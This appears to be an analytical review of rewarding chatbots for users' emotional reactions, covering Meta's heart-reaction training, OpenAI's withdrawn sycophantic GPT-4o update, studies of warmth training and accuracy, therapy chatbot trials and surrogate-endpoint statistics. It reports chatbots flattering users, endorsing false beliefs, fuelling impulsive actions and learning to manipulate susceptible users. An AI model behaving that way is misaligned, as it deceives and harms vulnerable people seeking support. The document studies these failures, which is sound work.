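Han and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and the moderate weight was a reasonable compromise by their measures. It produced more hearts and reduced helpfulness by 4%, compared with 16% at the high weight, and they saw none of the repeated goodbyes that the high weight produced. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. That might remove inappropriate goodbyes, but it would help less with a flaw that the helpfulness score also misses.

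The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the conversations that most resemble emotional support. The researchers found that the trained chatbots were more positive and cheerful, and that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. They did not measure whether the chatbots endorsed users' accounts more often.

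### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, partly on users' reactions. It released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A score that rewards cheerful language might have caught some of this, but one that rewards agreement with the user's feelings could have encouraged it.

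OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, adds that the update introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The problem may therefore lie more in the balance between reward signals than in the ratings themselves, as Meta's results also suggest.

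Before the release, some testers said that the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style, without explicitly mentioning sycophancy. Its automated tests did not detect the change, and users in A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly chosen groups, liked the new model. OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns. The A/B tests were a poor independent check because they relied on the same kind of immediate approval that the new reward had encouraged.

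OpenAI's account is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not an experiment, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. It is still valuable because it describes a failure in a product that people used for emotional support. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, that people had increasingly used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice over the previous year, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

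Average reactions can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2025) examines models that learn to target susceptible users. If one user in 50 rewarded a chatbot for encouraging them to act on impulse, the chatbot could learn to do this only with those users. It would behave well with the other 98%, and its average scores might even improve. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' chatbots likewise learned to treat users differently once told what each user wanted.

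### Warmer replies and wrong answers

A chatbot may become less reliable just by learning to imitate warm replies, even without a reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models to copy the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the largest was GPT-4o itself.

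The researchers tested the models on questions with known answers. Training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. One original model answered yes when asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, while its warm version answered that there were many differing opinions.

The study's abstract reports error-rate increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average across models and tests was 7.4 points. The larger figures presumably come from particular models or from harder versions of the questions. The accompanying press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reports 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which is a relative increase. The average relative increase was about 60%, because the original models made few errors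 on some tests.

The effect was larger in the situations that matter most for emotional support. Adding a sentence expressing sadness to a question widened the gap in error rates between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotion. A person in distress who has misunderstood a diagnosis would therefore be among those most likely to be told they are right.

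Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples used, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, and made consistently fewer errors than the warm models. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect on errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

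### Whether warmth caused the damage

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training conversations themselves caused much of the decline. A model that has learned to answer exam-style questions may get worse at them after training on long, casual chats, whatever their tone. To test this, the researchers assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies and, separately, on warm rewrites of them.

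The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained model, averaged over three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used: trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions.

| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |
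| Average | −6.3 points | −5.9 points |

On average, training on ordinary replies lowered accuracy as much as training on warm ones. This seriously challenges the claim that warmth lowers accuracy, because Ibrahim and colleagues had no models trained on the unaltered replies. However, the averages are equal only because of DeepSeek-R1. In the other two models, warm replies lowered accuracy slightly more, though these differences are small and could be due to chance.

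Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models had the same conversations and training as the warm ones but a different tone, so they should have got worse too if the conversations alone were responsible. But concise, direct replies may be good practice for factual questions, and that benefit could have hidden some damage from fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because the original replies had not been pushed towards coldness. However, rewriting may have improved the replies in other ways, which would hide some of the harm from warmth.

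Their training was also more intensive, with almost ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. Training on the original replies lowered two of the three models' scores on a mathematics test by 14 and 27 points. The warm models in the earlier study had no comparable loss on the same test. A general loss that large could hide a smaller effect of tone. Small models may also be more fragile, as the smallest one was in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, so the reply does not show what would happen with a model the size of GPT-4o.

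Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that tone sometimes matters by itself. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62% and its mathematics score from 92% to 85%. The model had no further training, so new training data can't explain these drops. Part of the trivia result may come from strict marking, which can penalise correct answers that are worded differently. The effect varied between models. The same instruction raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that instructions to be warm reduced accuracy, but less strongly and less consistently than fine-tuning.

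GPT-4o-mini kept its accuracy on trivia and nearly all of its accuracy in mathematics when it was instructed to be warm only about emotional matters. However, it scored lower for empathy on counselling questions than the version told to avoid emotional language altogether. The model apparently applied the instruction's warning against unnecessary warmth even to people who needed comfort.

The researchers tried to teach this distinction with a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version every reply was warm. In the other the tone depended on the subject, with direct answers to arithmetic and warm ones to personal troubles. Both versions did much less damage than the casual chats had. That supports the argument about training data, though many of the examples came from the same collections as the test questions, which would help any model do well. On a test of whether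 models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version lowered scores by 9 to 23 points. The version with varied tone lowered two models' scores by 6 and 8 points and raised the third's by 20. Uniform warmth therefore seems to have reduced honesty even when the training data resembled the tests.

The main dispute concerns people who are sad and mistaken, for whom Ibrahim and colleagues found some of their largest effects. Shi and colleagues also tested emotional messages, but not on the models trained on original replies. Their separate sycophancy test used opinion questions, on which the models agreed with the user more than 90% of the time even before training, so they had little room to become more sycophantic. A better experiment would train large models on original, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then give them questions from users who express sadness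 and a false belief.

### Measuring and rewarding empathy

Both studies also depend on automated measures of tone. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked warmth with a score that compares how probable a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that this score is higher for "Just OK." than for "That sounds really tough." They had people rate the empathy of different replies to the same message, then checked whether automated raters ordered pairs of replies as people did. The warmth score did so for only 31% of pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for 80%. Near-ties counted as errors, which lowers both figures.

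This flaw does not overturn the earlier study, because people confirmed that its warm models sounded warmer. It would be more serious if a developer used the score as a reward. Even the better raters matched people's ordering in at most 61% of pairs where the two replies were of similar length and differed only subtly in empathy. Much of their success on other pairs came from rating full, caring replies as more empathetic than brief factual ones.

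Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an empathy score was the main reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO while another language model rated how well the chatbot understood the person in each answer, how warmly it expressed that understanding and whether it met the person's unspoken need. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest. For example, ratings of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so a chatbot gains little from being warm if it misunderstands the person. A smaller part of the reward covered general quality, including accuracy, but the rating model judged this too, and no one checked the answers against known facts.

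After 500 training steps, the chatbot's empathy score on a separate set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29%, and its score for honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. Its mathematics and safety scores did not change, and its medical knowledge score improved slightly. The experiment can't show that rewarding empathy caused the losses, because it had only one training run and no comparison chatbot trained on a different reward.

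## What trials show about wellbeing after chatbot use

Much of the evidence on trained chatbots comes from language models that play the users, judge the replies, or do both. Randomised trials with people can show more about wellbeing. Chance decides who gets a chatbot, so if one group later fares better, the cause is probably the chatbot and not the kind of person who chooses to use one. Several trials have found that chatbots built for therapy reduce symptoms, and people often rated these chatbots as warm or supportive, but few trials tested whether the people who gave the best ratings also benefited most. In experiments on personal conflicts, people rated advice more highly when it left them less willing to make amends.

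Most of these ratings come from questionnaires that people filled in themselves. An automated rater can only estimate these answers, so the trials test emotion scores indirectly and under favourable conditions.

### Therapy chatbots and symptoms

In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States, 106 adults received the chatbot for four weeks and another 104 joined a waiting list. By week eight, symptoms had fallen by 51% among users with depression, 31% among those with generalised anxiety and 19% among those with eating disorders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. These figures cover change among users, so they include any recovery that would have happened without Therabot.

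Users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, comparing the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. But nobody in the trial received therapy from a person, so that comparison relies on studies of other patients.

Users in the Therabot trial said they felt better after talking to the chatbot, and they rated their working alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. They also had fewer symptoms after treatment. But the people on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate, so the trial can't show that a chatbot with higher ratings would have helped more. Developers who train on such ratings have to assume that it would.

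A larger trial included a second treatment. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with Kai, a chatbot that offers exercises from several kinds of therapy, to weekly group therapy with psychologists, or to a waiting list. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), covers 977 students and appears to describe the same trial, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. It gives these averages, on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 and a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100:

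| Group | Anxiety: before | Anxiety: 12 weeks | Anxiety: 3 months later | Wellbeing: before | Wellbeing: 12 weeks | Wellbeing: 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 54.9 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 53.0 | 50.4 | 49.3 |

In the main analysis, students in the Kai group ended about 2.2 points lower on anxiety than either of the other groups. They also scored 2.0 points lower on depression than the waiting list group, and had higher wellbeing than both groups. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. Most of the advantages lasted for three months after the programme ended, although only 64% of students answered the final questionnaire.

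Less than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety came from its users becoming calmer. The rest came from rising anxiety in the other two groups, during what Shoshani calls a period of prolonged national stress. Protecting students from such a rise is a benefit, but group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, which makes Kai's advantage over it less impressive. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, and that students who used the chatbot became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. They may have felt less need for it or come to rely on the app.

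Developers who use emotion scores usually want to choose between chatbots, and a comparison with a waiting list does little to help them choose. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, 60 used ordinary ChatGPT, and 43 used neither. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbots beat no intervention by almost the same amount (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations). On a second depression questionnaire, and on anxiety and wellbeing, neither chatbot had a statistically significant advantage.

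In Kuta and colleagues' trial, the therapy app did not clearly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and only 39% of the app's users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's. The trial also lost some people between random assignment and the first questionnaire, which may have made the groups less comparable. The main outcomes were symptoms and wellbeing before and after the three weeks, so the results do not show whether the conversations that felt best were the ones that helped.

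### Why a path through engagement is weak evidence

Shoshani and colleagues looked for a link between ratings and recovery. They asked students to rate Kai on 15 statements about its warmth, empathy and professionalism. They call this measure therapeutic alliance, but it is closer to perceived empathy than to the full working alliance.

They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an association into steps. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports standardised coefficients of 0.31 for alliance predicting engagement and −0.58 for engagement predicting symptoms. Multiplying them gives −0.18 for the indirect path from alliance through engagement to symptoms. (The paper's abstract gives −0.58 as the coefficient for alliance itself, but the product fits ReachMD's account.) If every step were causal, making students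 feel one standard deviation closer to Kai would reduce their symptoms by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

This is the best support in these trials for rewarding a chatbot that people find warm, but it is weaker than it looks because the trial randomised which students got Kai, not how warm each student found it or how many messages each one sent. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 users who gain nothing from extra warmth or extra messages. Half are determined to change. They rate the chatbot 5 out of 5 and send it 300 messages, and their anxiety falls by 4 points because they also start sleeping properly and seeing friends. The other half rate it 3, send 100 messages and improve by 1 point. A mediation analysis would find strong links from alliance to messages and from messages to recovery. Yet if the developer trained the chatbot until everybody rated it 5, the second half would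 still improve by only 1 point.

Students may also rate the chatbot more highly and keep using it because they already feel calmer, and the same may be true with human therapists.

Other results from the trial suggest that perceived warmth was not the main reason Kai helped. Dolan reports that students rated the chatbot as no less warm and professional than the psychologists who led the groups, yet anxiety differed between the two treatments by more than 2 points. Shoshani suggests that Kai's constant availability explains that difference, since anxiety often rises when no therapist is there. The loneliest students wrote about 2,490 words a week to Kai, twice as many as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. Shoshani and colleagues found that engagement statistically accounted for the link between having weaker relationships and improving more, but they had not planned that analysis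 and advise caution.

A better test is to change engagement and see what happens to symptoms. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They gave 322 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression a chatbot app from Limbic, which employs most of the researchers. Another 209 people got a digital workbook with the same exercises and lessons. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

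The randomised comparison by McFadyen and colleagues found no extra relief from the app over the workbook. Within the app group, people who chose its guided sessions had a larger drop in anxiety, but they probably differed from those who didn't, so engagement may not have caused the larger drop. The trial shows that a chatbot can greatly increase use without reducing symptoms any further. It doesn't prove that engagement is useless, because the workbook may have taught the same lesson in less time, and an hour of chat may not be equivalent to an hour of exercises.

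A good alliance doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Anna vs. Judith* compared two AI therapies for social anxiety with a waiting list in a trial of 102 people. Users formed an alliance with both chatbots early, and it remained stable. After four weeks, neither group was significantly better off than the waiting list, which had also improved substantially. A month later, users of the chatbot based on psychodynamic therapy were doing significantly better than the waiting list. With about 34 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an earlier effect.

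Some studies treat the relationship with users as a main result. Campellone (2025) concluded that developers can add generative AI to a digital mental health programme, with suitable safeguards, while maintaining the user experience and relationship. This matters because people abandon apps they dislike, but the trials by McFadyen and colleagues and in *Anna vs. Judith* suggest that symptoms should be measured separately.

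Training on alliance ratings would also be subject to Goodhart's law, because a chatbot could learn to raise the ratings by flattering users. Even if warmth did cause recovery among Kai's users, the mediation analysis does not show that ratings raised by flattery would reduce anxiety.

### One conversation about a breakup

A chatbot that challenges people can still get good ratings. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested overit, an app that holds a single conversation of about 20 minutes. The chatbot first asks what happened and looks for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough". It then asks for evidence for and against that belief, suggests other ways to see the breakup, and helps the person put into words what has changed.

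One call to a language model writes each reply, and another checks for five milestones, including whether the chatbot has challenged a belief and whether the person has expressed a new insight. This automated rater therefore tracks steps in rethinking an event, not improvement in mood. The researchers separated writing from checking because a model told to both support and challenge a person tends to offer only support.

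Researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup to one conversation with a chatbot or to questionnaires only. Among those who answered the follow-up seven days later, distress about the breakup had fallen by an average of 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the questionnaire group, on a 16-question scale. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for one conversation. By about five weeks, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations. The questionnaire group had largely caught up, so the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing how much people eventually recovered.

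About a third of participants did not respond at seven days. Only chatbot users saw a "recovery score" based on their first questionnaire, and having someone to tell might in itself have helped. Menzel and colleagues recommend comparing overit with a chatbot that offers support without challenging beliefs. Such a trial would be much more relevant to what emotion scores reward.

Users rated the app highly for empathy and support, at 6.26 compared with 4.78 in the other group, whose app had only given them questionnaires. Some users found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. The researchers tested whether insight explained the benefit, but did not test perceived empathy. The chatbot raised the share of people reporting a sudden insight by 44 percentage points, and people who reported one improved by 4.03 points more than those who didn't. Multiplying the two gives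 1.77 points, about a third of the chatbot's effect. This analysis is stronger than the one for Kai because people were randomly assigned to use the chatbot. However, insight was not randomly assigned, and people who were about to recover anyway may also have been more likely to have one.

Menzel and colleagues also mention a study of 12 single-session digital programmes for depression. Nearly all brought immediate improvement, but only two still had an effect four weeks later. Judged only by mood scores taken at the end of the session, nearly all 12 would have seemed effective.

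### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Most people who seek support from a chatbot use a general one, often for months. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss anything they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one. The engaging voice was more expressive in both its intonation and what it said.

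The preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) were about loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These outcomes are closer to wellbeing than a user's mood during a chat, and they are what someone worried about companion chatbots would want to measure.

The results do not suggest that an emotionally expressive chatbot is harmful in itself. After adjusting for time spent and people's starting levels, users of both voices were slightly less lonely than text users and less dependent on the chatbot. Dependence was lowest with the engaging voice (coefficient −0.11 relative to text, compared with −0.07 for the neutral voice). The neutral voice, rather than the engaging one, was associated with less socialising and more problematic use among people who talked to it for longer.

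Adjusting for time spent weakens these comparisons. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and to the text version for 4.4, so the type of chatbot affected how much they used it. Someone who spends six minutes a day on a text chatbot may be keener or lonelier than someone who spends six minutes with an engaging voice. Comparing people with equal use can therefore bring back differences between the groups that random assignment had balanced.

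With every version of ChatGPT tested, people who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Fang and colleagues did not assign people to longer or shorter use, so loneliness may have led to the longer chats. By contrast, students who sent Kai more messages had less anxiety. The two trials involved different chatbots, people and outcomes, and neither can show what would happen if a training reward led people to talk for longer. A developer who treats engagement as a sign of wellbeing could cite the Kai result, but the ChatGPT result conflicts with that view.

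People assigned a personal topic each day ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A single wellbeing score might have hidden both differences. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across the whole trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or the season had caused either change.

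### Advice that people prefer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that ratings and good outcomes can move in opposite directions. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, with a chatbot over eight rounds.

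The third experiment in the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* used two GPT-4o chatbots. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how good the chatbot's responses were. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The average of those three answers measures willingness to repair the relationship.

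The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after endorsement than after disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
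| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received endorsement gave the chatbot higher quality ratings, trusted it more and were less inclined to make amends. The effects were smaller in the real conflicts than in the imagined ones, perhaps because people had already formed their views, but all were in the same direction. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A developer who used the quality ratings as a reward would have trained the chatbot to favour the replies that made an apology less likely.

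These are group averages, so they don't show that the individuals who liked endorsement most became the least willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured ratings and intentions immediately after the exchange, and didn't check whether people apologised in real life or whether their relationships were better or worse a month later. They didn't measure mood either, although being told they were wrong probably didn't cheer people up more than being endorsed did.

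The lack of a neutral group makes it harder to tell how large the harm was. The half-point gap in willingness to repair could mean that endorsement lowered it, that criticism raised it, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral group would have been difficult to create because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Apologising is also not always the better outcome. The Reddit forum had blamed the posters in the imagined conflicts, but in the live experiment the disapproving chatbot may have blamed some people who had nothing to apologise for.

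In the first experiment, half of the replies were friendly and personal, and half were neutral and machine-like. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, which supports the distinction between emotional validation and endorsement. An emotion score that rewarded only warmth might therefore have little harmful effect on these attitudes, but one based on how pleased the user is would probably reward endorsement as well.

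The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be why they made people less willing to repair the relationship. For example, "You deserve better" doesn't mention the sister, whereas "Did she say why she didn't come?" does. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and did not test whether adding the other person's perspective would remove the harm.

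Users often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair", so they could not be relied on to notice the problem. In the second experiment, the effects of endorsement were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. People thought less of a reply when told that an AI rather than a person had written it, but this did not weaken the reply's effect on their judgment. Adding a question about fairness or honesty to a user survey would therefore do little to correct a reward based on approval.

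### The missing comparison

None of these trials, and apparently no other published trial, randomly assigned people to chatbots that had been trained to different degrees to raise an emotion score. Fang and colleagues varied emotional style and Cheng and colleagues varied endorsement, but both did so through instructions. Instructions change the behaviour the researcher asks for, but training can also produce habits that nobody intended. Meta's tests with heart reactions did vary the strength of a trained reward among real users, but they did not measure users' wellbeing afterwards.

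Without such a trial, we can only combine results from different studies. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that raising the share of approval-seekers among simulated users from zero to half made a chatbot endorse about 16 to 22 more at-fault posters in every 100. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, endorsement in place of disapproval lowered users' willingness to repair a relationship by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. If both results carried over to real users, and each extra endorsement replaced disapproval, the average at-fault user would become about 0.1 points less willing to make amends. That average is small, but the whole effect would fall on the roughly one-fifth of at-fault users whose replies had changed. The estimate also leaves out the training's other effects, including any comfort it gave them.

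## How to test whether a score tracks wellbeing

It can take years to learn whether a drug helps people live longer, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as whether a tumour shrinks. They call this kind of substitute measure a surrogate endpoint. An emotion score becomes a surrogate endpoint when a developer uses it to decide which chatbot is better for people.

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still worsen the outcome it stands in for. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that won approval because it reduced irregular heart rhythms, which were associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of cardiac death. Both the reduction and the association were real, but they weren't enough to establish how the drug would affect survival.

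### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers often check this with four conditions, set out in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*. For a new version of a chatbot compared with an old one, they would be:

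1. The new version improves users' wellbeing.
2. The new version raises the emotion score.
3. Users with higher emotion scores have better wellbeing.
4. After adjustment for the emotion score, the version a person used makes no significant difference to their wellbeing.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because the score must capture everything the new version does for people. But a small study can meet it by accident, since small studies find few significant differences. Meeting it also does not prove that raising the score improves wellbeing. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For example, someone who has just found a job may be more cheerful in the chat and less depressed six weeks later, whatever the chatbot said. The 2024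 guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### An example with three versions

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to raise a mood score, measured on a scale of 0 to 100, and saves a lightly trained version and a heavily trained one. The developer randomly assigns each user to the original chatbot or one of the two trained versions. Users complete a depression questionnaire before they start and again six weeks later.

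| Version | Mean emotion score | Average fall in depression score | Fall predicted from the pattern among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Lightly trained | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Heavily trained | 80 | 3 | 6 |

Within each version, users whose emotion score is 10 points higher improve by 1 point more on average. If the standard deviation is 10 for the emotion score and 3.3 for the improvement, the correlation within each version is 0.3. Combining equal numbers of users from all three versions still gives a correlation of about 0.15. But a developer who chooses the version with the highest average score will release the one whose users improve least.

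Prentice's criteria might not have prevented this. All four hold in a large enough comparison of the original version with the lightly trained one. The lightly trained version scores 10 points higher, and its users improve by 1 point more, exactly as the pattern among users predicts. The prediction fails only for the heavily trained version.

A correlation between scores and wellbeing among users of one version does not justify training a chatbot to raise the score. Those users all talk to the same chatbot, so their scores differ largely because of their own lives and how they respond. Differences between versions come from what training changed. For example, the heavily trained version may have learned to endorse users' accounts more often. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the equivalent problem in cancer treatment, where a drug can improve a surrogate that predicts survival but also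 have a direct toxic effect that cancels the benefit.

### Effects across many versions

Statisticians responded to this problem by comparing treatment effects across trials. They check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, and report a trial-level R², the share of variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. Weir and Taylor describe a hierarchy of evidence with biological plausibility at the bottom, correlations among patients in the middle, and this relationship between treatment effects, measured in randomised trials, at the top. The therapy records from Talkspace and the California clinic would put emotion scores in the middle.

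Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the idea to AI products, treating each product change as a trial. He proves that Prentice's conditions can hold within every comparison even when effects on the score don't predict effects on the outcome, and that the reverse can also happen. Agreement with human raters doesn't guarantee that a score tracks the outcome either. In one of his illustrations, an automated judge recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one. This bias turns a real improvement of 2 percentage points into an apparent decline of 0.25 points. Scoring more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

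Random error, by contrast, makes a good surrogate look weak. In another illustration, the true R² is 0.6, but noise in both measurements reduces the observed value to 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know how noisy each measurement is. Schultzberg did so with 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy, using a language model's ratings of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The corrected R² for predicting clicks was only 0.023. This is a mild example, since clarity shouldn't be expected to predict clicks especially well, but it shows that a precisely measured score can still be a poor surrogate.

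Germany's health technology agency, IQWiG, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85, according to Weir and Taylor. Meeting this threshold would take about 15 versions of a chatbot, even with an observed correlation of 0.95. Meta found the same correlation when it tested its heart-reaction score, but with ten versions, the interval would start at about 0.80. No one has published a similar test of an emotion score against users' later wellbeing.

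Medicine often falls short of this standard too. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug authorisations that relied on surrogates. For 61% of them, the reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival. In another review, reported treatment effects were 28% to 48% larger in trials that used surrogates than in trials that used the outcomes patients care about.

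### Four tests before training

A developer can rule out many poor scores before paying for a trial. The tests below start with the cheapest. For each test, the developer should decide what counts as failure before looking at the results.

The first test is whether the score agrees with the person's own report. Real users rate how they feel after a conversation, and the developer compares their ratings with the score. The score fails if it matches the ratings no better than a crude alternative, such as the mood of the user's opening message. It also fails if it overestimates how users feel by more for one version of the chatbot than for another. If the score measures how empathetic a reply is, the developer needs to ask users a different question, such as whether they felt understood.

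The second test is whether the score helps predict users' later symptoms once their starting symptoms are known. As with the therapy records, a score may identify who is most unwell without showing who will improve. To check, the developer predicts later symptoms from starting symptoms alone, then repeats the prediction with the emotion score added. The score fails this test if adding it doesn't improve the predictions for new users.

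Small studies can't settle whether a score tracks wellbeing. *Confiding in AI* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, analysed 52 users of the companion app Replika over 21 days and found no correlation between how much they liked the chatbot and their wellbeing. A study of 52 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.38 or larger. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest relationship, but it doesn't support using preference as a stand-in for wellbeing.

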